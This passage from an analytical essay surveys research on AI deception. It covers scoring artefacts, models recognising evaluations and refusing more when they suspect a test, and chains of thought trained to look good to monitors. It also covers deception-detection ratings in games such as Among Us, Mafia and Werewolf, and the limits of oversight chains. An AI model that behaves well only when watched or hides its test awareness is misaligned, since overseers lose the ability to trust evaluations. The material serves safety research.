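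The next step is to give the same questions to every generation of models since GPT-4. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a series for deception or for theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), so we don't know whether these abilities improve gradually or suddenly. Evidence from other settings is suggestive at best. As GPT-3 models got larger, people found it steadily harder to recognise their news articles as machine-written. Game ratings cover many more models, but they depend on the opponents. The finding that GPT-4 struggled with double bluffs is now three years old, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

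### When the scoring makes the jump

Hagendorff's word "emerged" is part of a wider dispute over whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an "emergent ability" as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model's answers can improve steadily while its score stays at zero. Giving partial credit would show the improvement.

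A version of this objection applies to the burglar tests. Hagendorff set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero or almost zero. At that setting, a model almost always gives its most probable answer, even if the alternative is nearly as probable. A model might have a bias toward whichever option comes first and a weaker preference for the deceptive room. As long as the bias is stronger, the model always picks the first option and scores 50%, because the deceptive room comes first half the time. Once the preference becomes even slightly stronger than the bias, the score jumps to 100%, even if the preference grew gradually over a dozen versions of the model. Researchers could check for this by recording the probability a model assigns to each option, as well as the option it picks.

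Long deceptions produce jumps for a different reason. Suppose a deception takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The whole deception then succeeds with probability p^10.

| Success per step | All ten steps succeed | At least one slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

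If the rows are four generations of a model, its success per step rises by 19 percentage points while its chance of completing the deception goes from about one in nine to nine in ten. If a single mistake exposes the deceiver, the jump in the middle column is a real change in what the model can get away with, even though its success per step rose gradually. But success per step, in the left-hand column, is better for forecasting. A developer who recorded only completed deceptions would see failures in the first two generations and might relax, while one who recorded each step would have reason to expect trouble in the third.

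If "usually" means more than half the time, the window in this example contains two generations and closes before the third. Its length depends heavily on how long the deception has to last. A deceiver needs about 93% success per step to have an even chance of getting through ten steps, but 99.3% to get through a hundred with the same odds. The model in the last row completes nine in ten of the short deceptions but would complete only 37% of the long ones. Models may therefore fail at elaborate deceptions for several generations after they have mastered brief ones, which gives some support to Goertzel's remark about the web of lies.

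The quality of the detector matters just as much. The table assumes that the detector notices every slip. If it notices only half of them, a model that slips at 10% of its steps is exposed at only 5%, and its chance of getting through all ten steps undetected rises from 35% to 60%. In this example, a generation of progress would raise the model's chance by the same amount.

The steps in a real deception are not independent. A model that notices its own slips may be able to explain them away, which would make long deceptions easier than the formula implies. But each new lie has to fit the earlier ones, so the steps may also get harder as the deception goes on. A new training method could also raise the success rate per step abruptly, and finer scoring would reveal that jump but not prevent it.

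### Recognising a test

Deception also requires several abilities at once. Chen and colleagues group them as perception (understanding the world and oneself), planning, and performing (carrying out the deception). A model that lacks any one of these will fail, so deception can appear suddenly when models gain the last one, even if the others have been improving for years.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It bears directly on whether there is a stage at which deception can be detected but does not yet succeed, because a model needs this ability to behave well only when watched.

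Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this ability grows smoothly with size. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A language model processes text in layers. For each layer, they averaged the activations on prompts that resemble tests, subtracted the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and used the difference as a probe. They then measured how well it separated 400 other prompts and kept the result from each model's best layer. These results rose with size along a power law:

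awareness = a × size^b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Chaudhary and colleagues hoped that this would allow developers to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

There are good reasons to doubt the curve. Chaudhary and colleagues measured awareness as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that scored 0.3 counted as much as one that scored 0.7. This distance cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must break down at some size. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives more chances for one layer to score well by luck. The most serious problem is that the researchers left out Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, because its results looked anomalous and its training data might have included test questions. Qwen was also the family in which awareness did not rise with size. The researchers refer to 15 models but name only ten in the families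 they kept.

Manek (2026) repeated the exercise in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, using more model sizes per family and adding Qwen. He used similar probes and also asked each model whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both measures.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
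|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

In Qwen, the probe scores rise, fall and then partly recover. In Gemma, Google's open-weight family, they fall steadily, and its smallest model is the best of all eleven at recognising a test when asked. With 400 prompts, differences of two or three hundredths could be noise, but Gemma's decline is much larger. Manek also found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. The smooth curve therefore seems to have depended on which families Chaudhary and colleagues included.

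Neither study compares generations of models. Developers usually release the sizes in a family together, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma is from the same generation as the smallest one. A new generation also brings different data and training methods, and these comparisons can't measure the effects of those changes.

A model's answers may show no sign that it knows it is being tested, even when a probe finds that information inside it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open-weight models and found a layer in each where a probe could separate test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. They then had GPT-5.4 check the models' answers to 1,000 questions from a test of honesty for signs that the model knew it was being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Such signs were hardly more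 common when the probe rated a prompt as more test-like, with a correlation below 0.19 in every layer of every model. Some of what the probe detected may have been ordinary differences in style between test questions and chat. Even so, someone who relied on a model's own remarks could easily miss information inside the model that it was in a test.

### Growth inside a training run

Comparing finished models doesn't show what happens during training. That can be studied in OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions of the model saved during training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tested these versions on 444 harmful requests, with eight answers to each, and counted how often the model's chain of thought included the possibility that it was being tested.

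The share of the model's chains of thought that mentioned a test rose and fell over the four stages of training. It was about 1.2% at the end of the first stage, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. It rose sharply in the second, in which the model imitates sample answers, and collapsed in the third, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, in which the model earns rewards for answers that can be checked automatically, the share grew by about half on average and more than doubled on one set of requests.

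Part of this is imitation. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the sample answers for the second stage, and 21% of its answers to a selection of safety-related prompts mentioned that it might be being tested. The growth in the last stage is harder to explain, because the institute has not released the model's answers from that stage. OLMo 3.1, which differs from OLMo 3 only in having about three more weeks of that stage, mentions being tested roughly twice as often.

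Heidari and colleagues tested the same model family at successive stages of training, using their honesty questions, and found a different pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after the first stage to 3.4%, 3.8% and finally 6.1%, with no collapse in the third stage. In these studies, the rate starts low and later training raises it, but how it changes in between depends on the questions.

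The leading commercial models show a similar rise. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini more often mentioned that they were being tested after the training against scheming, and also after ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at their capabilities. Anthropic reported a steady increase during the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.5. A later fall in such remarks would not necessarily mean that models recognise tests less often. Anthropic accidentally trained two newer models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, in a way that put pressure on their chains of thought, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. A model trained this way could recognise a test without mentioning it.

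OLMo, at least, was more likely to refuse the same request when its answer mentioned a test. The gap was modest and varied a good deal, but it generally widened during the last stage of training. A developer who judged the model by its refusals in tests would have thought it a little safer than it was.

Growth of this kind matters because the window is measured in releases, and a lot can change between two of them. Suppose a developer's last release succeeds at 80% of the steps in a ten-step deception, and the next one passes through 90% during training and finishes at 95%. The public sees a model that nearly always fails at the full deception, then one that usually succeeds. The version that would have failed about two times in three existed only for a few weeks on the developer's computers. If the developer saved that version and tested it for deception, it could still have learned from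 the results, provided the model was already attempting deception and someone had time to act before release. Regulators and independent testers who see only finished models would have missed that version.

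## Skill ratings for deceiving and detecting in games between models

The burglar in Hagendorff's tests never got better at spotting tricks, but real detectors do improve. The stage at which deception can be detected but does not yet succeed therefore ends only if deceivers get far enough ahead of detectors. Games between models measure both skills at once, because one player has to mislead the others while they try to identify the deceiver.

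### A killer in a locked house

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had four OpenAI models play a text-based murder mystery. The players start in a locked four-room house. The innocent players win by finding a hidden key and escaping, or by banishing the killer. The killer can murder anyone in the same room, but everyone else there will know who did it. After each murder, the survivors each make a short statement and then vote simultaneously on whom to banish.

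Each match consisted of 50 or 100 games in which one model played the killer and one model played all the innocents. The table shows the percentage of games in which the innocents banished the killer. The models are ordered from least to most advanced.

| Innocents | GPT-3 Ada as killer | GPT-3 Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32 | 48 | 14 | 25 |
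| GPT-3 Curie | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 68 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 66 | 72 | 46 | 26 |

O'Gara compared every pair of killers that faced the same innocents, which gave 24 comparisons from six pairs of models and four sets of innocents. The innocents banished the more advanced killer less often in 18 of them. On average, they banished the less advanced killer in 51% of games and the more advanced one in 36%.

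Sixteen of those 18 results come from comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the two GPT-3 models, which did worse every time. In the other eight comparisons, the more advanced model did better only twice. Curie was usually a worse killer than the smaller Ada, and GPT-4 was no better overall than GPT-3.5. So the table shows a large improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but no steady improvement within either pair of models.

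The innocents improved at the same step as the killers. On average across the cells, GPT-3 innocents banished GPT-3 killers in 44% of games but newer killers in only 20%. Newer innocents banished newer killers in about 40%. A developer who kept using the old detectors would have seen the catch rate fall by more than half, and upgrading them would have prevented most of that drop.

O'Gara infers that the more advanced killers were harder to catch because they were more persuasive. Players who had seen nothing and had to rely on the discussion were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons. The more advanced killers were not more careful about witnesses. They committed 20% of their murders in front of somebody, against 21% for less advanced ones, and killed about as many people per game. O'Gara's inference is plausible, but the more advanced killers also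 tended to wait longer before the first murder, which may have affected what the other players knew.

Discussion gives a killer the chance to lie, but it helped the innocents more. When Curie played every role, the innocents banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 32% and 43%, a difference small enough to be luck over 100 games each way. Some Curie killers still apparently deceived witnesses. Curie players who had seen the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion, but only 70% of the time after hearing the killer's denials. GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted for the killer, with or without discussion.

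### Better impostors, no better crewmates

Two years later, the Among Us study gave each model two ratings, a deception Elo for its play as an impostor and a detection Elo for its play as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, and assigned models to the seven seats at random. They resampled the games 1,000 times to see how much the ratings depended on which games were included.

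Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were much better impostors than the other models. But as crewmates they were about as good as smaller models and models without that training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also plotted both ratings against the models' release dates and fitted a curve to each. Newer models had higher deception ratings, but detection ratings showed no such trend. If that holds generally, each generation will fool its contemporaries more often than the last one did, and the stage at which deception can be detected but does not yet succeed is ending.

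In a separate set of 400 games, two open-weight models played against each other. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, won more often as an impostor, while Phi-4, with about 15 billion, won more often as a crewmate.

The detection rating measures detection only roughly, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks. Mixed teams are another problem, because an impostor is one of two teammates and a crewmate is one of five. If a team is as strong as its average member, the same gain in one player's skill would affect results two and a half times as much for impostors as for crewmates, and the rating formula doesn't correct for this. The flatness in detection may partly come from good detectors sharing a crew with four players who ignore them.

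### Two plateaus

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed a three-part rule relating a model's general ability to its skill at a particular game. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with ability until the model plays as well as anyone can. Beyond that point, further ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses.

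If g is general ability, the two thresholds are g₁ and g₂, and the lower and upper plateaus are E₁ and E₂, then a model's rating at the game is:

- E₁, when g is at or below g₁
- E₁ + α × (g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, when g is at or above g₂

The slope α is the number of points a model gains at the game for each point of general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They admit this measure is imperfect, since people may vote for the answer they like more rather than the more intelligent one.

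The first test of the rule used a simple counting game. Two players take turns to advance a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The perfect strategy is to land on 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The ratings were flat for weak models, rose for middling ones and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy, though the pattern was somewhat irregular at the lower end.

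Each deception game needs two lines, one for the deceivers and one for the detectors. Their slopes determine how the contest changes as models improve. Suppose detectors have a slope of 1.2 and deceivers 0.8, and they start evenly matched. If the next generation gains 100 points of general ability, detectors gain 120 points at the game and deceivers 80. The 40-point difference raises the detectors' expected win rate from 50% to about 56%. With the slopes reversed, it would fall to about 44%.

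The plateaus make this kind of forecast risky. Deceivers on the lower plateau look harmless for several generations, and nothing in their ratings shows that they are about to improve. If detectors reach their upper plateau first, only the deceivers improve in later generations.

Engels and colleagues then applied the method to Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf. Five villagers played against one mafia member, with three rounds of talk before each vote, and the mafia member won once only one villager was left. Skill in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but it rose faster for the villagers. This is the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found, and it is more encouraging for detecting deception.

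This result is reassuring only if detectors keep up with deceivers. Engels and colleagues estimated how a trusted model would do against a deceiver rated 400 Arena points above it, using a chain of increasingly capable models, each vetting the next. Even with the best number of links, the whole chain would succeed only 13.5% of the time in Mafia. This is an extrapolation, because the best and worst models on their list were only 274 points apart.

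Engels and colleagues also studied debate, which some researchers hope will let a weak judge supervise strong models. Two debaters defended opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and a judge who couldn't see the source material picked the winner. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, better judges were right more often, but better debaters were no more likely to mislead them. The researchers had expected this, since a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

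We therefore can't learn much from debate about a deceiver that nobody contradicts. Even with an opponent present, the estimated success rate across a 400-point gap was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

### Why Among Us and Mafia disagree

Both studies came out in 2025 and had language models play games with a hidden minority. They differ in at least five ways that could explain why one found faster progress in deception and the other in detection.

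| | Among Us | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | Two of seven players | One of six |
| Ways to win | Votes, killings, tasks, time limit | Votes and killings |
| Progress measured by | Release date and type of training | Chatbot Arena rating |
| Models | 18, including reasoning models | 14, with no reasoning models |
| Detecting team | A random mixture of models | One model in every seat |

Neither study tested any of these explanations directly. Engels and colleagues mention that the results could change with more mafia members, more roles or players of unequal ability, but they ran only one configuration.

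The choice of models may explain why the Among Us and Mafia results differ. Reasoning models produced the striking result in Among Us, and no reasoning models played Mafia. Perhaps training a model to reason helps it plan a deception more than it helps it see through one. But in the 400 games between Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, neither of which is a reasoning model, the stronger model was still the better impostor and the worse crewmate. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a quirk of either model could have produced the result.

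Having two impostors could matter because they can vouch for each other and vote together, while a lone mafia member has to do all the lying. Extra ways to win may also reward impostors for planning their movements well, which reasoning models may be good at whether or not they can lie. Both explanations are conjecture.

Changing a game's rules can shift the balance a great deal even when the models stay the same. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play every role in Werewolf, with 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The Seer can learn another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone from the wolves. Under the usual rules, the Seer could reveal itself at once and have the Doctor protect it every night, which left the wolves with little to do. The villagers won 73.4% of those games. Restricting the Doctor, letting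 tied votes pass without an elimination and rotating the order of speakers and voters brought their win rate down to 56.7%. These results don't show that rules affect which side improves faster, which is where the two studies' findings differ.

The different measures of progress may also contribute. Arena voters judge ordinary answers, so a model may get much better at planning without gaining many Arena points. Its deception would then seem to improve quickly relative to its general ability. Release date has a different weakness. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and both appear as new on a plot by date.

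The make-up of the detecting team seems to me the most promising explanation. In Mafia, all five villagers were the same model, so a better detector improved the whole team. In Among Us, it improved only one of the five crewmates. Detection would therefore look flat in Among Us and steep in Mafia even if models had improved by the same amount. Hoodwinked also used one model for all the innocents, and detection clearly improved from the GPT-3 models to the later ones. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation, but it would be easy to test by rerunning Among Us with the same model as all five crewmates.

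### One liar, one witness, one vote

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single decision. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The mafioso always kills a villager on the first night, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso has to deny being the mafioso, and the remaining villager has to decide whether to believe the mafioso or the detective.

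Costa and Vicente describe the result with three numbers: m for the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d for the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v for how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

When the mafioso and the detective are equally convincing, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The same is true when v is zero, because the villager is guessing. If the detective is ahead by 0.6, the mafioso has a 35% chance against a villager with v = 1 and a 23% chance against one with v = 2. A more sensitive villager helps whichever of the two is more convincing, even when that is the mafioso.

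They fitted the formula to 14,000 games between ten models. To check it, they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the line-ups and predicted the results of the rest. The squared error was 76.6% lower than from predicting 50% every time. The predictions were worst where the mafioso was most likely to win.

The next table comes from their raw win counts. Each figure covers 500 games the model played with and against the same five models.

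| Model | Wins as mafioso (%) | Wins as villager (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 54 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33 | 63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 56 |

The three small models, Mistral, Qwen and Llama, were poor at both roles. Among the others, skill in one role did not reliably predict skill in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the better liars but the worst villager, and its votes were right only 50.6% of the time, about chance. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. These villagers had no teammates to reduce their influence, so mixed teams can't fully explain why strong models sometimes detect deception badly.

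The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of liar. Averaged over all ten mafiosos, the liar won 9% of games when Grok 3 Mini played both the detective and the villager, and 49% when Mistral 7B played both. Replacing the worst liar with the best raised the win rate by only 20 percentage points. Against Grok 3 Mini, these models are well inside the window in which deception can be detected but does not yet succeed, while against Mistral 7B they are almost out of it.

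Detection also depends on the detective sharing its information. GPT-5 Mini, the best detective, did so in the first round in 99.8% of games. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, so the villager often had no accusation to assess.

Small differences between the models' deception scores are not very reliable. A mafioso who happened to speak last won 41% of the time, compared with 35% overall. When Costa and Vicente replaced their instructions of about 800 words with a 12-word version, the models' new deception scores correlated at only 0.5 with the old ones.

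### Werewolf and the newest ratings

The largest of these studies is the Werewolf contest in Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games between models that were leading as of February 2026, using the rebalanced rules, with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four villagers. A plain win rate would partly reflect how often a model drew the easier side, so the researchers estimated each model's contribution in each role and combined these into a net rating, on which zero means breaking even.

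| Model | Net rating (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 |

In this contest, skill at deceiving and skill at detecting went together at the extremes. Both Gemini models made positive contributions as werewolves and on the village side, while GPT-5 mini made negative contributions in every role. Between these extremes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they had learned without attracting suspicion.

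These models date from the same period, so the ratings show which was best in early 2026, not whether deception had improved since 2025. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that comparisons over time are difficult because companies keep releasing new models and withdrawing old ones. A new model's rating shows little about change over time unless some of the old opponents are still available to play it.

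A model's rank in one game also doesn't carry over to the next. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at Werewolf but eighth out of ten at two-player poker, where it lost money overall. GPT-5.2 came first at poker and third at Werewolf. Poker players deceive through their bets, without talking, so the two games may draw on different abilities. But results can differ even between similar roles. GPT-5 mini was the best detective in Mini-Mafia but a poor Seer in Werewolf, although both roles consist largely of convincing others of something only the player knows.

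*SocialGym* (2026) compared ten models across several kinds of game. The six highest-rated models all did better in games with hidden roles than in games where everyone could see everything. GPT-4o, for example, was rated 1115 with hidden roles and 1024 without. The four smallest models did worse with hidden roles, and one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, was rated 857 with them and 959 without. Ratings also varied more in longer games, with a standard deviation of 26 in single-round games and 89 in open-ended ones. These results fit the idea that weak models are exposed when they have to keep a deception going, but we can't tell from a combined rating for hidden-role games whether the strong models gained by deceiving or by detecting.

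*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 37 models, including the leading models of autumn 2026, at Word Association, which is a poor substitute for a game where some models lie and others try to detect the lies. GPT-5.5 scored 458, while its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 241, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. If deception ratings are as uneven, a developer can't assume that the newest model is the best liar and would have to test each release against the same opponents.

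## How models deceive in games, and how they compare with people

A model with a high impostor rating is good at fooling other models, but it might not fool people, because they notice different things. A few research groups have tested this by having people and AI play the same game, usually Werewolf.

### People and models at the same table

*Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) reports an early test in which an agent called Deep Wolf joined four people in five-player games. Deep Wolf won 29% of its games as the werewolf, while people won 52% of theirs. It did as well as people when playing an ordinary villager. But as the Seer, who has to persuade the others of something true, it won 25% of its games and people won 60%. Deep Wolf may therefore have been unconvincing in general rather than especially bad at lying.

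Later that year, *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) tested an agent that combined a language model with a strategy learned through trial and error. When the other six players were copies of the agent, it won more often than a person in the same seat, both as a werewolf and as a villager, but when the other six were people, it won only about as often as a person did. The people knew which player was the AI, which may have made them warier.

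People may also detect deception that models miss. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), one person joined eight AI players in each game. The werewolves won less often than in games without a person, and people were often suspicious of AI werewolves that could fool other AI players. However, only 13 people took part, and they didn't win significantly more often than the AI players.

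Developers can tune an agent for human opponents. *MultiMind* (2025) had eight volunteers each play ten games of a short version of Werewolf with four AI players. The MultiMind agent, which chooses what to say by predicting whom the others will suspect, won most often and received the fewest votes from the volunteers. Its advantage in votes from all players was smaller than in games between AI agents. The researchers think this is because training its predictions on human play made it better at deceiving people and perhaps slightly worse at deceiving models.

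*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) tested whether people could identify AI players, rather than whether they could identify liars. People played Werewolf without knowing whether any of the others were AI, and then judged whether each player was. They were right about GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, 76.6% of the time, but right about an agent trained specifically for the game only 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. They may still have known when that agent was lying.

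These experiments don't show a trend across generations of models. Each group built its own agent and used its own rules, so the improvement from Deep Wolf to an agent that matched people may have little to do with better language models. The most recent experiments date from the first half of 2025, before GPT-5. Nobody appears to have tested successive models against people under the same rules.

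### Guessing the mafia from a transcript

Researchers can also compare people and models in separate games. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, collected 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents and 28 between people. They removed the players' roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly older OpenAI model, to name the two mafia members in each game.

The accuracy of such a detector can indicate how well the mafia deceive, because their task is to look like everyone else. If they do this perfectly, the detector can only guess. Two names picked at random from ten players include at least one of the two mafia members about 38% of the time (1 − 8/10 × 7/9). The further the detector's accuracy is above 38%, the more the mafia have given away.

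Each AI game had two mafia members and eight bystanders, and players had two and a half minutes to talk before each daytime vote. Each agent repeatedly decided whether to send a message or wait, instead of speaking in turn as in most AI versions of the game. Kao and colleagues adapted this design from *Time to Talk* (2025), in which a language model joined people in 21 games of Mafia and timed its messages much as they did. The human games came from an earlier study that recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

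The table shows how often the detector named at least one mafia member, depending on how many days of the game it had read.

| Days read | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Overall, the detector found at least one mafia member in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones. It found both in 8% of the AI transcripts and 13% of the human ones. The human games had fewer players on average, so guessing would also have done better on them than on the AI games, but only by two or three percentage points for finding at least one mafia member and less than one point for finding both. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this kind of game.

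The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports that the result holds regardless of the day, but it reverses on day 4, which few games reach. The overall percentages also count the same game up to four times, once for each day. Even if every transcript were independent, a gap as large as this one (52% versus 59%) would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

Differences in style also complicate the comparison. The AI players wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six, for totals of roughly 29,500 words per AI game and 430 per human game. The extra words could make the AI mafia easier to catch by giving the detector more evidence, or harder to catch by making the clues harder to find. All the AI players were also the same model, so a mafia member could blend in by writing as it always does. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector did better when it read more days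 of a game, so the length did not overwhelm it. But each extra day also adds new evidence, which could outweigh the harm from extra length.

The detector's explanations show that it also used the other players' votes and accusations. If GPT-4o bystanders are poor at finding the mafia, their votes help the detector less, and it will do worse no matter how well the mafia lie. Researchers could check both problems by removing the votes and having a model rewrite all the messages to the same style and length. They would still need human readers to find out whether the AI mafia could fool people.

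### Vague talk and outright lies

A transcript can also show what kind of deception a model uses. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text games of Among Us with four to eight players, all of them instances of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta. They used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive remarks into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (being misleadingly vague).

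Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive remarks and falsification only 2.2%. One example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Such a remark is hard to catch because it contains little to check. Equivocation also did little to help the impostors. They won most of the games, but how much they equivocated, falsified or concealed did not predict which ones. The outcome depended on how many impostors there were and whether the crewmates voted anyone out.

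This is the clearest example so far of deception that is hard to notice and of little use. A developer who searched these games for clumsy lies, hoping to learn from failed attempts, would have found very few.

Milkowski and Weninger think that training models to avoid falsehoods doesn't stop them from being vague. They also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.57, and interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under pressure. That is plausible, but more ejections require more meetings, which produce more talk of every kind. Equivocation was also the most common label for remarks by crewmates, who had no role to hide, so some of what Gemini labeled as deception may be Llama 3.2's usual style.

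Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that other models behave very differently. In *Lies We Can See*, they built a version of Among Us in the video game Minecraft, where models see the scene, walk around and can fake tasks in front of witnesses. They classified the impostors' deception in 192 games. Only 0.6% of all deceptive acts were equivocation. About 92% of the impostors' verbal deceptions were specific false claims, such as invented alibis and accusations, almost the reverse of what Milkowski and Weninger found.

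Ahn and colleagues suggest that impostors who can act don't need to hedge, but there are other possible reasons. Ahn's team used different models, and half of their impostor set-ups included worked examples of deceptive tactics. They also counted hedged speech as concealment, although counting it as equivocation would raise equivocation's share of spoken deception only to about 8%. Whether a model lies or equivocates seems to depend heavily on the model and its instructions, so a detector built for one could easily miss the other.

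Impostors who invented more alibis, a bolder kind of lie, were also no more likely to win. Those who killed without witnesses and then fled were much more likely to win, though Ahn and colleagues admit that some of this is just good play. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, only seven by voting out both impostors and the other 98 by finishing their tasks.

At least some small models still deceive clumsily. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model with nine billion parameters, once defended itself in a meeting by saying "I am James, I am the Imposter". In other games it told the crewmates that it had been pretending to work, or that it was trying to coordinate an alibi.

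More careful planning can also backfire. When Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5 mini reason for longer before acting, its win rate as an impostor fell from 58% to 21% over 24 games. It kept putting off kills until nobody could see, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks. Waiting for the best moment to act, as the AI does in Bostrom's treacherous turn, works poorly when delay helps the other side.

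### The same crewmates against stronger impostors

Ahn and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes close to measuring the window. Qwen3.5-9B played all the crewmates, and three different models played the impostors. They then trained the crewmates on 2,200 examples of correct votes from earlier games and repeated the test. "Caught" is the percentage of all impostors that the players ejected, and "correct" is the percentage of ejections that removed an impostor.

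| Impostors | Caught, before training | Correct, before training | Caught, after training | Correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 44 | 64 | 31 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 19 | 38 | 38 | 46 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 13 | 25 | 31 | 42 |

Before training, the crewmates caught far fewer of the larger impostors than of the smaller ones. Against Qwen3.6, their ejections were no better than picking at random from the starting group of eight players, two of whom are impostors. Training removed most of the difference between larger and smaller impostors. It did not make the crewmates larger or more capable in general, so at least part of their earlier failure came from not knowing what to look for.

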